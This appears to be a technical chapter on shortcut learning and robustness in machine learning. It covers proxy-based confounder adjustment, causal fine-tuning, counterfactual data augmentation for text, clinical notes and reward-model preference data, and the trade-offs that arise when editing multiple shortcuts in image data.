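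*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes how the ZIN method infers environments that were not recorded. ZIN learns to turn extra information into weights over a fixed number of environments, and it assumes that every training environment is a mixture of that many basic ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that a predictor that uses only core features and minimises the training loss is optimal in any new environment whose core features all occurred in training. The proof assumes that core features determine the label in the same way in every environment. The guarantee does not extend to core features absent from training, which could include those of children's lungs if all the training scans came from adults.

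### Using a proxy for the hidden confounder

Files that omit the confounder may still contain a proxy, meaning a recorded variable that depends on it. Suppose the files record the scanner's brand but not the hospital. Hospital A made 90% of its scans with brand P, and hospital B made 20% of its scans with that brand. Within each hospital, the brand has no link to illness or to the marker.

If the hospital were on record, back-door adjustment would remove the confounding. This is the general form of the earlier calculation of P(ill | do(marked)), with u for the hospital:

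P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u)·P(u)

Landeiro and Culotta applied the same adjustment to text classifiers in 2016. Adjusting for the brand instead of the hospital removes only part of the confounding. The adjusted chance of illness is 66% with a marker and 31% without, compared with 74% and 26% before adjustment. Some confounding remains because each brand's scans come from both hospitals, and among scans of the same brand, a marker is still evidence that the scan came from hospital A.

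The proxy can do better if we know how often each hospital uses brand P. Of the marked scans, 83% come from brand P. If a is the share of marked scans from hospital A, then

0.9a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.83

and a is 0.9. Among marked scans of ill patients, 88.1% come from brand P, so the same calculation attributes 97.3% of them, or 720 out of 740, to hospital A. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the full table for both hospitals, and back-door adjustment then gives the correct 50%.

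Researchers can also use a proxy to adapt a predictor to a new mix of hospitals without new diagnoses. If 34% of the scans in a new archive come from brand P, hospital A must have supplied 20% of the archive's scans. Then 62% of marked scans come from ill patients, as in the earlier example with that share. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* addresses this kind of problem, and Tsai and colleagues showed in 2024 that proxies can support such adaptation without first reconstructing the hidden variable.

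The calculation relies on several assumptions. The brand must be linked to illness and the marker only through the hospital, so the calculation would be wrong if technicians used the better scanner for sicker patients. The proxy must also have enough distinct values, since two brands can't distinguish three hospitals. The brand rates must be estimated, for example from a small sample of scans whose hospital is known. Only the mix of hospitals may change, which excludes the third hospital that marks every scan.

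A weak proxy also magnifies random error. The calculation divides by the difference between the two brand rates, here 0.7. If the rates were 55% and 45%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share of brand P would become an error of ten points in the estimated share of hospital A.

### Causal Fine-Tuning

Many datasets don't record the shortcut, the environment or a usable proxy. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposes a training method for such datasets. The method relies on assumptions about the causal graph because pooled examples alone can't identify the stable features.

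In their basic graph, a text X affects its label Y, a hidden variable U affects both, and a new environment changes how U affects X. The aim is to predict Y from P(Y | do(X)), which ignores what the text reveals about U. This graph doesn't determine P(Y | do(X)) from observations of X and Y, so Yu and colleagues divide the text into three measurements:

- R₀ is the representation of the text in a pretrained language model before fine-tuning.
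- R₁ is its representation in the same model after fine-tuning on the labelled data.
- Φ contains low-level features from the model's first layer.

They assume that R₀ and R₁ depend on each other only through C, the stable content that determines the label. Each also has a separate spurious cause, and a new environment changes only the one that affects R₁. Φ affects the label only through C, although hidden variables may link Φ to the label and to R₁. Under these assumptions,

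P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | Φ′, C)·P(Φ′), summed over all values Φ′ of the low-level features

During training, a small network learns to compute C so that R₀ and R₁ give similar values of C. An extra term in the loss keeps the network from giving every text the same value. The classifier then combines the C of one text with the Φ of another random text, which breaks the link between a text's low-level features and its label. For a new text, the method averages the predictions over 20 random choices of Φ.

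The method treats whatever the two representations share as the stable content, which is questionable. If a review contains the word "Amazon", the pretrained model may represent that word both before and after fine-tuning, and the method would then treat it as stable. Yu and colleagues do not claim that language literally follows their graph. They expect the method to behave like ordinary fine-tuning when the two representations offer no useful contrast.

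They tested it on BERT, an older language model, using positive and negative reviews from Yelp and Amazon. In one experiment, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to "the" and "and", and the suffix matched the label in 90% of training reviews. In another, they inserted strings that named a website. The table compares F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100) for ordinary fine-tuning, stochastic weight averaging (SWA) and Causal Fine-Tuning (CFT). SWA averages a model's weights across training and makes no causal assumptions.

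| Test data | Ordinary fine-tuning | SWA | CFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes on Yelp, 90% match | 92.9 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| Suffixes on Yelp, 50% match | 71.2 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
| Suffixes on Yelp, 10% match | 49.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Website names, 90% match | 91.4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Website names, 50% match | 64.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 |
| Website names, 10% match | 37.8 | 47.4 | 49.2 |

CFT clearly outperforms ordinary fine-tuning when the correlation weakens or reverses, but the model still relies on the shortcut. A model that ignored the suffixes would score about the same in the first three rows, whereas CFT's score falls by 35 points.

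CFT compares less favourably with SWA, which did better on the shifted suffix tests for both Yelp and Amazon reviews. When Yu and colleagues made the suffix signal four or eight times as strong on Amazon reviews, CFT moved ahead, but by no more than 1.3 points. With website names, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant at a 70% or 50% match, and Yu and colleagues report no significance test for the larger shifts.

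Two ablations give some evidence that the proposed mechanism matters. When Yu and colleagues replaced R₀ with a second copy of R₁, the score at a 10% match with website names fell from 49.2 to 37.2, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning. Predicting from C alone gave 42.3, so averaging over other texts' low-level features also helped. But in the suffix experiment, the label determined the suffix, with some randomness, and no hidden variable affected both. Yu and colleagues deliberately departed from their graph in these tests, so the results show some robustness to planted shortcuts but don't test the method on a real hidden confounder.

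The advantage over ordinary fine-tuning also shrank as the training set grew, and it was no longer significant at around 7,000 reviews per class. This is possibly because a larger dataset with the same 90% correlation contains more counterexamples, which makes them harder to memorise. For a shortcut like this one, collecting a few thousand more reviews may work as well as the causal method.

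## Counterfactual examples in text

Weighting, balancing and comparing environments all use existing texts. Researchers can also add counterfactual examples, which can supply combinations of label and shortcut that are rare or missing in the original data.

### Two kinds of edit

An editor can change the content that determines a text's label, which reverses the label, or change the suspected shortcut, which leaves the label the same. In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to make edits that reversed the label while changing as little of each text as possible.

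Eisenstein's example of reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi can illustrate both kinds. Suppose 100 sentences mention pizza, 75 of them positive, and another 100 mention sushi, 25 of them positive. One of the sentences is "The pizza was delicious".

| Edit | New sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Label-reversing | The pizza was disappointing | Negative |
| Label-preserving | The sushi was delicious | Positive |

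If the editor adds a copy of every sentence, edited to reverse its label, the 75 positive pizza sentences yield 75 negative ones and the 25 negative pizza sentences yield 25 positive ones. The data then contain 100 positive and 100 negative sentences about pizza. If the copies instead swap the dish and keep the label, the sushi sentences yield 25 positive and 75 negative sentences about pizza. The totals are the same, so with either method the dish no longer predicts the label.

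The two kinds of edit require different knowledge. Swapping the dish breaks only the correlation between dish and label, so someone must already suspect that the dish is a shortcut. A label-reversing edit requires only an understanding of what decides the label. Because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged, it breaks the label's correlation with everything in that text, including shortcuts nobody has noticed. But the unchanged text can also include core features, and the edit breaks their correlation with the label too.

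### Editing only some of the core features

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed this problem with linear regression. In their model the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times a constant, plus independent noise of variance 1. The core features have the same constants in the training and test data, but the shortcut's constant may differ between them.

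Suppose four core features have a constant of 0.5 each and one shortcut has a constant of 1. The four core features together are exactly as informative as the shortcut, because the squares of their constants add up to 1. Regression on the original examples gives each core feature a weight of 1/6 and the shortcut a weight of 1/3.

The editor now adds a label-reversing copy of every example, moving all four core features from the average for one label to the average for the other. Each value of the shortcut therefore appears once with each label. The shortcut's weight falls to zero and the core weights rise to 1/4, which gives the best linear model that ignores the shortcut.

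If the editor changes only one core feature, the other three also appear once with each label. Nothing in the augmented data distinguishes those three from the shortcut, so regression gives them no weight either and puts all the weight on the edited feature. The accuracy in each case follows from the model's assumptions.

| Training data | Shortcut as in training | Shortcut unrelated to label | Shortcut reversed |
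|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only | 92.1% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Plus edits of one core feature | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Plus edits of two core features | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus edits of all four | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Editing one feature out of four is therefore worse than no augmentation if the shortcut no longer predicts the label, but better if the shortcut's correlation with the label reverses.

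Joshi and He give a general condition under which incomplete edits do worse than no augmentation when the shortcut stops working. Let m be the edited features' share of the summed squares, so m is 0.25 when the editor changes one of the four features. They measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the output of the model trained on complete edits. Without augmentation the error is 1/6, and they conclude that incomplete edits give a larger error when m is below about 0.767.

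That threshold appears too high. The proof omits the correlation between edited and unedited core features, which exists in the test data because both depend on the label. With this correlation included, the error after incomplete edits is (1 − m) / (2(1 + m)), which is larger than 1/6 only when m is below 0.5. The accuracies in the table are consistent with this, since editing two of the four features gives the same 76.0% as no augmentation. Partial editing can still do harm, but over a narrower range of m than the published threshold implies.

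### What crowdworkers' edits taught a language model

Real text has no list of core features, so Joshi and He tested the idea by sorting crowdworkers' edits into types. The task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). One premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it. Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" produces a contradiction. Training only on verb edits doesn't teach a model that changing a number can also change the label.

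They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 700 original examples and 700 edited copies, all with the same type of edit. For comparison, they trained it on a similar number of unedited examples from the same dataset, SNLI. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, in per cent. The rows show the training data, and the columns show the type of edit in the test data.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
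|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but reduced accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. This pattern fits the linear model. Training on phrase replacements reduced accuracy on other types of change less, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of them.

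The 14-point drop on negation is uncertain because the test had only 80 examples, so the drop amounts to about 11 of them. When Joshi and He repeated the experiment with different samples of training data, the gap was 9 points. With 7,000 training examples, 10% of them edits, both models scored 77.3%. Ordinary examples vary every core feature to some extent, so enough of them seem to keep a model from relying too heavily on the edited feature.

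Incomplete edits did not always hurt accuracy, either. A second task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 683 of its 9,427 training examples were edits. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on replaced phrases from 69.0% to 80.8% and improved accuracy on every other type of edit. Training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced phrases, to 66.7%.

The variety of edits mattered more than their number. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but mixed in more types of edit, accuracy rose on MNLI, an inference dataset from other genres of text. But when they trained on more of the crowdworkers' edits without controlling the mix, the advantage over unedited examples disappeared at around 2,000 examples. RoBERTa, the stronger of their two language models, scored 70.0% on MNLI after training on edited data and 73.8% after training on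 the same amount of unedited data. Bowman and colleagues had found in 2020 that an edited example costs about as much to collect as a new one, so for RoBERTa the money would have been better spent on new examples.

Edits can also create spurious correlations. Crowdworkers can quickly turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not", but doing this repeatedly makes negation a better clue to the label. In SNLI, hypotheses with a negation word were already mostly contradictions, and Joshi and He found that the edits made this imbalance worse. On MNLI examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, their models were 63.3% accurate after training on unedited data and 55.7% accurate after training on edited data.

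The edits also strengthened a second known bias. When nearly all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and it was entailment even more often in the edited data. It is unclear whether the stronger bias made models worse, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on the test for this bias.

### Rewriting a clinical note in another caregiver's style

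Label-preserving edits are a natural choice when the source of the shortcut is known. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, and caregivers have different writing styles. A model that predicts diagnoses from clinical notes can therefore learn to recognise a caregiver's style, and it may fail at a hospital that assigns patients differently. The caregiver plays much the same role as the hospital in the X-ray example, except that each note's author is recorded.

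Feder, Wald and colleagues (*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, 2023) proposed estimating what other caregivers would have written about the same patient and adding these notes to the training data with the diagnosis unchanged. If every patient had a note from every caregiver, a caregiver's writing style would carry no information about the diagnosis.

A caregiver's style is hard to separate from the kind of patient that caregiver usually sees. Suppose one doctor mostly treats people with high blood pressure and always records the readings. A language model imitating this doctor's notes may add invented readings to the note of a patient whose blood pressure nobody mentioned. Feder and colleagues reduce this risk by matching patients with similar medications and lab results.

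For clinical notes, they edit the numerical representation that a language model computes from a note, instead of the words. To estimate the discharge summary that a new caregiver would have written for patient i, they find a similar patient j whose summary the new caregiver did write. The same caregiver must have written the earlier progress notes of both patients. The estimate is

i's new summary = i's progress note + (j's summary − j's progress note)

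This borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences. It assumes that the new caregiver would have changed both patients' notes in the same way.

It also assumes that the recorded patient data capture everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the content of the note. If the sickest patients go to a senior doctor and the records don't show how sick they were, part of what looks like that doctor's style is the severity of the patients' illness. The method would then change medical content while keeping the diagnosis. So it can handle a shortcut that comes from a recorded caregiver, but a hidden confounder that affects which caregiver a patient gets can still bias the results.

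### Adding edits compared with weighting

Weighting the existing notes by caregiver and diagnosis requires no counterfactual edits. With unlimited data and perfect edits, both approaches lead to the same classifier, but both have weaknesses when data is finite.

Feder and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error. Because weighting relies on a few rare examples, its bound gets worse as the dependence between caregiver and diagnosis grows. The bound for edited data avoids this but includes a penalty for the difference between estimated notes and real ones. Collecting data from more patients shrinks the sampling error under both methods but doesn't remove the penalty for bad edits.

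They checked this in a simulation with eight caregivers, where they could deliberately make the edits incomplete. With 600 training examples and a strong correlation, edits that moved the style only about a fifth of the way towards its target still did better than weighting. As the sample grew, weighting overtook them.

In principle, edits could also create examples for a group that has none, which weighting cannot do. The matching procedure loses much of this advantage because it also matches patients on diagnosis. If a caregiver has never written about a condition, there is no patient j to match.

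To test the method on real notes, Feder and colleagues trained models on records from a Boston hospital's critical care units and evaluated them on separate collections that stood in for other hospitals. In extracting clinical conditions, models trained with the edited data had precision more than 7 points higher and recall more than 8 points higher than models with ordinary training. Weighting, IRM and GroupDRO gave smaller gains.

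The table below covers two other tasks. The first, scored by F1, is to find private details that remain in clinical notes after names, dates and other obvious identifiers are removed. The second, scored by accuracy, is to predict restaurant ratings from reviews. The researchers selected reviews in which mentioning the food correlated with the rating, and used GPT-4 to rewrite reviews to add or reduce mentions of food.

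| Training method | Private details, same source | Private details, new source | Reviews, original data | Reviews, planted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85 | 64 |
| Weighting | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 68 |
| Language-model rewrites without matching | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80 | 62 |
| Rewrites or estimates with matching | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84 | 75 |

Unmatched rewrites did not improve performance on new data in either task, so asking a language model for more examples was not enough. Matching clearly outperformed weighting on the reviews, but by only about 2 points on the private details. The comparison between matched and unmatched rewrites on the reviews is not quite even, because the matched method added 2,537 rewrites and the unmatched one only 1,000.

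The clinical results are encouraging because the shift between hospitals occurred naturally. For the same reason, they don't show that caregivers' writing style caused the original errors, since hospitals also differ in their patients and record-keeping.

### When the editor has to guess

A text rarely states everything an editor needs to know to rewrite it. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyse what goes wrong when an editor considers only the most likely context.

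In their example, a model predicts whether a product review is helpful, which shouldn't depend on whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward, so they use a positive tone if they like the product and a negative tone if they don't. The rest are sarcastic and use a positive tone if they dislike the product and a neutral tone if they like it. Half of each group like the product.

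An editor who reads a positive review can be 90% sure that its writer likes the product. If so, the counterfactual is what the same person would write if they disliked it, which is a negative review. If the writer was being sarcastic, they already dislike the product, and the correct counterfactual is what they would write if they liked it, which is a neutral review. An editor who assumes the writer is sincere will produce the negative review in both cases. A model trained on the edited data then learns that positive and negative tones are equally compatible with helpfulness, but it can still treat a neutral tone differently.

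This failure occurs only if the training set has no neutral reviews. In the example, only sarcastic reviewers write neutral reviews, so an editor who saw one would know the reviewer was sarcastic and correctly produce a positive copy. That copy would connect the neutral tone to the other two.

The proof uses a numerical example where this solution is unavailable. The input is X = Z + 2U. Z is the shortcut, equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and U is the background, equal to −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If X is 1, either Z = −1 and U = 1, or Z = 1 and U = 0. The first case is twice as likely, so the editor assumes it, changes Z to 1 and gets X = 3. In the second case, changing Z to −1 would have given X = −1.

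Repeating this for every value of X connects 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but it doesn't connect the two pairs to each other. A model can therefore make one prediction for positive inputs and a different one for negative inputs, although a prediction unaffected by Z would have to be the same for all four values.

Mouli and colleagues recommend editing under every likely context, or sampling contexts in proportion to their probability. They ran no experiments, so it is not clear how often the problem matters in practice. It should be worse when the editor is a language model trained on confounded data, because the context it infers will tend to reproduce the correlation that the edits are meant to remove. The doctor with the blood pressure readings is an example, and matching on patient data helps because records replace some of the guessing.

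### Edits written and checked by language models

Language models can now write thousands of label-reversing edits. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used such edits to address known faults in SNLI. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always with the label "contradiction". A small network that saw only the hypotheses, without the premises needed to do the task properly, was still right 61.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

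Román Jaimes kept each hypothesis fixed and had GPT-5-mini change the premise until a different label applied. For example, hypotheses with "tall human" were always neutral in the original data. GPT-5-mini added "tall" to a premise about a man standing in front of a class, so that it entailed "A tall human standing". Since every selected hypothesis now has two labels, a model that ignores the premise can't get both examples in a pair right. This design also avoids the problem with inserted negations, because any new words go into the premise. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged each edit, and only edits that both accepted stayed in the data.

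The table shows how further training on these pairs changed a network already trained on SNLI. Consistency is the share of test pairs in which the network classified both the original and the edited example correctly.

| Further training | Accuracy on original data | Consistency on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
| Edited pairs only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| Edited pairs mixed with as many ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

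Training on the pairs alone made the network forget some of what it had learned. Adding a new random sample of ordinary examples on each pass through the data prevented most of this forgetting without reducing the gain from the pairs.

The gain needs independent confirmation. All 468 test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so the network may partly have learned how GPT-5-mini edits premises. The procedure also never produces a neutral example, because it turns entailments into contradictions and vice versa, and neutral examples into one or the other. A network that could recognise an edited premise could therefore rule out the neutral label. A test on pairs written by people would show whether the gain depends on these patterns.

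Edits can also be useful outside the training data. *UNMASK* uses label-preserving edits to find out which suspected shortcuts a trained classifier relies on. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and writes a short program to check for each one. Statistical tests select the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate samples. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks that the meaning is preserved. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably after the rewrite, the pattern counts as a shortcut.

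Of ten patterns that correlated with a label in MNLI, the test confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa. One pattern, which combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, correlated very strongly with its label, yet neither model relied on it. For film reviews, the test confirmed none of 13 patterns. Those patterns were mostly sentiment words, and BERT's predictions hardly changed when a rewrite expressed the same sentiment in other words. Eisenstein said that correlation alone could not make this distinction.

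The confirmed patterns can serve as groups for the balancing methods, so nobody has to label examples by hand. In a test on toxic comments, refitting BERT's last layer on such groups raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. Only about 1 point of the gain came from excluding the one pattern that failed a stricter version of the causal test, so most of it came from finding good patterns.

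The check depends on the quality of the rewrites. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label. A rewrite may also remove several patterns at once, and then the measured effect can't be attributed to any one of them. The procedure also can't find shortcuts that nobody can express as a short program, such as general writing style, which is the main concern with the clinical notes.

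### Preference pairs

Reward models, which score a language model's answers, learn from comparisons in which people preferred one answer to another. *UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a collection of such comparisons, for surface patterns. An apologetic refusal almost perfectly predicted which answer was preferred in questions about safety, and headings and other formatting helped predict it in questions about factual accuracy. These are only correlations, because the study did not test whether any reward model uses them. Some may not be spurious, since refusing a dangerous request is often the right answer.

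Both kinds of edit carry over to comparisons. A common way to train a reward model r is to assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

In the earlier "Happy Monday!" example, suppose one answer in each comparison has the greeting, and that answer wins 60% of the time because of Monday's heavier traffic. If nothing else in the text explains this, the reward model will give the greeting a score of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

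One possible repair is to add an equal number of pairs that contain the same answer with and without the greeting, labeled as ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, the greeting wins 55% of the time and its score falls to 0.20, so the correlation is weaker but still present.

Moving the greeting works better, and is the equivalent for preference data of swapping pizza and sushi. The editor copies each original comparison, moves the greeting to the other answer and keeps the same winner. The answer with the greeting wins 40% of these new comparisons, which brings its overall win rate to 50% and the score to zero.

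For a reward model, the equivalent of a label-reversing edit is to insert a factual error into an answer and mark the original as better. Such pairs teach the model to respond to accuracy, whereas moving the greeting only teaches it to ignore the greeting.

Moving the greeting is justified only if readers didn't care about it. If some of the 60% reflected a real preference for friendly openings, the edited comparisons would misrepresent what readers wanted and train the reward model to ignore something they valued.

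## Editing data when there are several shortcuts and some edits are wrong

Swapping pizza for sushi, or moving a greeting from one answer to another, breaks one known correlation. Photographs often contain several shortcuts, and an editor may know only some of them. Large sets of edits also include mistakes, because checking every edited picture by hand is rarely practical.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

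Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that methods for reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. They built UrbanCars, a dataset for distinguishing city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture shows a vehicle on a city or country background, with a second object beside it, such as a stop sign or a cow. In the training data, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the pictures and neither matches in 0.25%, which is about 20 pictures out of 8,000.

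Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects the pictures where neither shortcut matches the label, so Li and colleagues also measure accuracy on pictures where only one shortcut is mismatched. Alavi repeated their benchmark with several methods, including JTT, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model misclassified.

| Test pictures | ERM | JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Same mixture as in training | 98.5% | 92.2% |
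| Only the background mismatched | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Only the object mismatched | 88.4% | 75.8% |
| Both mismatched | 37.1% | 75.7% |

JTT doubled accuracy on the hardest pictures but lowered it by almost 13 points on pictures where only the object was mismatched. Li and colleagues measure a shortcut's effect as the gap from each method's ordinary accuracy. By that measure, JTT cut the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2, mostly because its ordinary accuracy fell. The results varied by several points across the three runs, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

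Li and colleagues found multiple shortcuts in natural data too. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation pictures reduced the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, from 76.1% to 49.4%, but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Results were mixed for a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which are meant to reduce reliance on texture. Its accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points, which suggests that it relied on the watermark more than the standard version did, but its overall accuracy fell by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard version, which suggests that it relied on the watermark less.

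### How unedited shortcuts outvote the core feature

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model that has one core feature and any number of shortcuts. Each feature agrees with the label at a fixed rate, and the features are independent among examples with the same label. The salience of a feature with rate p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

By Bayes' rule, a feature that points to one label multiplies the odds of that label by p / (1 − p). Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. With equally common labels and unlimited data, logistic regression learns exactly these sums, so the margin of an example is

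core salience + saliences of the shortcuts that agree − saliences of the shortcuts that disagree

if the core feature agrees with the label. The model is right when the margin is positive.

Suppose an editor gives a shortcut a random value in every training example and keeps the labels. The shortcut then agrees with the label half the time, so its salience is ln(1) = 0 and it drops out of the sum. Coverage is the set of shortcuts that the edits randomize.

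For example, suppose the bird in a picture agrees with the label 85% of the time, the background 95% and a watermark 90%. Their saliences are 1.73, 2.94 and 2.20. A shortcut is flipped if it disagrees with the label. The table shows the margins of pictures in which the bird agrees with the label.

| Shortcuts edited | Neither flipped | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
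| None | +6.88 | +0.99 | +2.48 | −3.41 |
| Background | +3.93 | +3.93 | −0.46 | −0.46 |
| Watermark | +4.68 | −1.21 | +4.68 | −1.21 |
| Both | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.73 |

Before any editing, the model correctly classifies pictures in which only the watermark is flipped, because the bird and the background together outweigh the watermark. Editing the background removes its contribution, and the bird alone does not outweigh the watermark, so the margin on these pictures falls from +2.48 to −0.46. The worst group's margin improves from −3.41 to −0.46 but is still negative. The model therefore fails on two of the four groups instead of one, although it has one fewer shortcut. If the watermark is edited as well, the model classifies all four groups correctly.

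Editing a shortcut lowers the margin by that shortcut's salience in every group where it agrees with the label. The model starts to misclassify a group if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that salience. In the worst group, every unedited shortcut disagrees with the label, so the margin is the core's salience minus the total salience of the unedited shortcuts. Each additional edit raises this margin, so editing more shortcuts can't lower worst-group accuracy, even while other groups get worse.

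Editing every shortcut isn't always necessary, because the core only has to outweigh the unedited shortcuts combined. If the bird agreed with the label 99% of the time, its salience would be 4.60, more than either shortcut's but less than their sum of 5.14, so editing either one would be enough. Editing the most salient shortcuts first requires the fewest kinds of edit.

Robustness lowers accuracy on the training distribution when the core feature is unreliable. If the bird is 85% reliable, a model that uses all three features is right on 97.4% of pictures from that distribution, while one that uses only the bird is right on 85%.

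The result also depends on the editor changing every training example. If the editor randomises the background in only half of them, the background still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time, and its salience is 0.97 instead of zero. In Alavi's simulations, editing half of the examples produced only 35% of the predicted losses in other groups.

A similar rule holds for noise-free data when training reaches the maximum-margin solution. A feature's salience is then the square of its size, as in the earlier calculation with one shortcut.

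### How many wrong edits training can tolerate

An image editor asked to replace the background of a bird photo may also redraw the bird. A validator, often another model, decides which edited examples to keep. A false accept is an example it keeps with the old label even though the edit changed the content that determines the label, such as a picture labeled "waterbird" in which the bird is now a landbird.

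Let p be the rate at which the core feature agrees with the label before editing, and δ the share of false accepts among the training examples. A false accept reverses the core's agreement, so the new rate is

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

For every group to be right, the core's salience must exceed R, the summed salience of the unedited shortcuts. The logistic function σ(R) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R)) turns log-odds back into a probability, so the new rate must exceed σ(R). Solving for δ gives the largest share of false accepts that training can tolerate:

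δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1)

This assumes the two labels are equally common. Otherwise the model also learns to favour the more common label, which works against the rare one like another unedited shortcut. To correct for this, Alavi adds ln((1 − π) / π) to R, where π is the share of the rare label. The table uses p = 0.99 and the same two shortcuts.

| Shortcuts left unedited | σ(R) | Tolerance, equal classes | Tolerance, 21% of birds are waterbirds |
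|---|---|---|---|
| Background and watermark | 0.994 | None | None |
| Background | 0.95 | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Watermark | 0.90 | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Neither | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |

With both shortcuts unedited, the worst group fails even without false accepts. Editing more shortcuts raises the tolerance for false accepts because the weakened core feature then has fewer shortcuts to outweigh. Editors who cover only the most obvious shortcut therefore need the most accurate validator. When only the watermark is unedited, class imbalance lowers the tolerance from 9.2% to 1.9%.

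Under maximum-margin training, a single false accept can be enough to remove all weight from the core. Suppose the unedited shortcut matches the label in every training example, and let the core and this shortcut have sizes a and b and weights w₁ and w₂. The margin is a·w₁ + b·w₂ on a genuine example and −a·w₁ + b·w₂ on a false accept. Training maximizes the smaller of the two, b·w₂ − a·|w₁|, which is largest when w₁ = 0. The edited shortcuts do not change this result if their values vary enough between examples.

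In a simulation by Alavi, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This is the reverse of the earlier result that one example with a flipped shortcut can remove the shortcut from the maximum-margin solution. Penalising large weights restored some tolerance of such errors, because the model no longer had to fit the bad example.

### Tests with exact edits

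Readers can check the additive rule and the tolerance formula in a few lines, but they have to take more on trust with the experiments. Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint. AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, interpret the results and write the text. An AI model reviewed the proofs, and no person audited the edited pictures. The preprint reports several failed predictions, which makes it easier to judge, but nobody has independently replicated it.

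In simulations that satisfied the linear model's assumptions, 99.4% of the changes in group accuracy went in the predicted direction, and the measured tolerance for false accepts was within one percentage point of the formula's value. These results support the mathematics but don't show that image networks behave the same way.

The first image test used the cat and dog pictures described earlier, with their four artificial shortcuts (a corner patch, a tint, a border and a faint grating). Alavi generated the shortcuts with a program, so every edit was exact. A network trained with ERM scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0.0% in the worst group. Editing all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

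The experiment covered all 16 combinations of edited shortcuts. Editing one more shortcut changed accuracy significantly in 72.5% of the comparisons, and 97.6% of these changes were in the predicted direction. If the newly edited shortcut agreed with the label and an unedited one was still flipped, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

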